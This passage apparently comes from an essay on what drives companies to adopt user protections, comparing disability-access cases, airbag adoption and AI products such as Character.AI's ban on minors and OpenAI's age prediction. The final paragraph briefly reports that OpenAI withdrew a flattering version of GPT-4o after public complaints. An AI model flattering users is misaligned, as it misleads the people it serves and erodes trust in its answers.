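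Exclusion can be right if the product does more harm than good. But the company compares the cost of protection with its own revenue and ignores what users would lose. A teenager who finds a chatbot useful for homework, for example, loses that help along with the danger. Character.AI's restriction, California's temporary ban on AI toys and Britain's planned social media ban for under-16s could all deprive users of benefits in this way.

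Disability law prevents companies and institutions from excluding users more effectively because exclusion is itself the violation. A university could not meet its duty by keeping blind students out of a course that used the Kindle, but it could stop using the device for everyone, so its threat not to buy mattered to Amazon. A law that required companies to offer children a safe version, instead of only forbidding an unsafe one, would give companies a similar reason to build the protection, although some might leave the market altogether.

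### Where the cases disagree

Character.AI and OpenAI do not fit the theory that richer companies have more reason to be careful. Character.AI is much poorer, yet it adopted the stricter protection, a ban on minors, after almost exactly the same lag as OpenAI's age prediction. It had little revenue from minors to lose, so the cost of protection probably mattered more than the company's ability to pay damages.

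The evidence on standards and lawsuits is also mixed. Standards appear to work better in the comparison of government websites with online shops, but Netflix's settlement produced more captions than the 2010 law required. Enforcement may explain the difference. Netflix made one specific promise to an organisation that could take it back to court, whereas many website owners can settle cheaply with a plaintiff who never checks whether the site was fixed.

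Competition delayed captions, but it eventually sped up the adoption of airbags. In the 1990 model year, a third of the cars that American manufacturers sold in the United States offered airbags, compared with 6% of Japanese manufacturers' cars. Two years later, the Japanese companies had overtaken them. Buyers disliked the automatic belts that many companies had used to meet the rule, and surveys showed growing interest in safety. Drivers were also choosing protection for themselves, so carmakers had a reason to compete on safety that social media companies lack.

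Some of the fastest changes came without a lawsuit, a standard or a large buyer. Public complaints or criticism led OpenAI to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o, FoloToy to stop selling its talking bear and Facebook to hire more people who could read Burmese. But publicity does not oblige a company to keep a protection once attention has moved on. Twitter appointed accessibility staff after public criticism and later laid them off.
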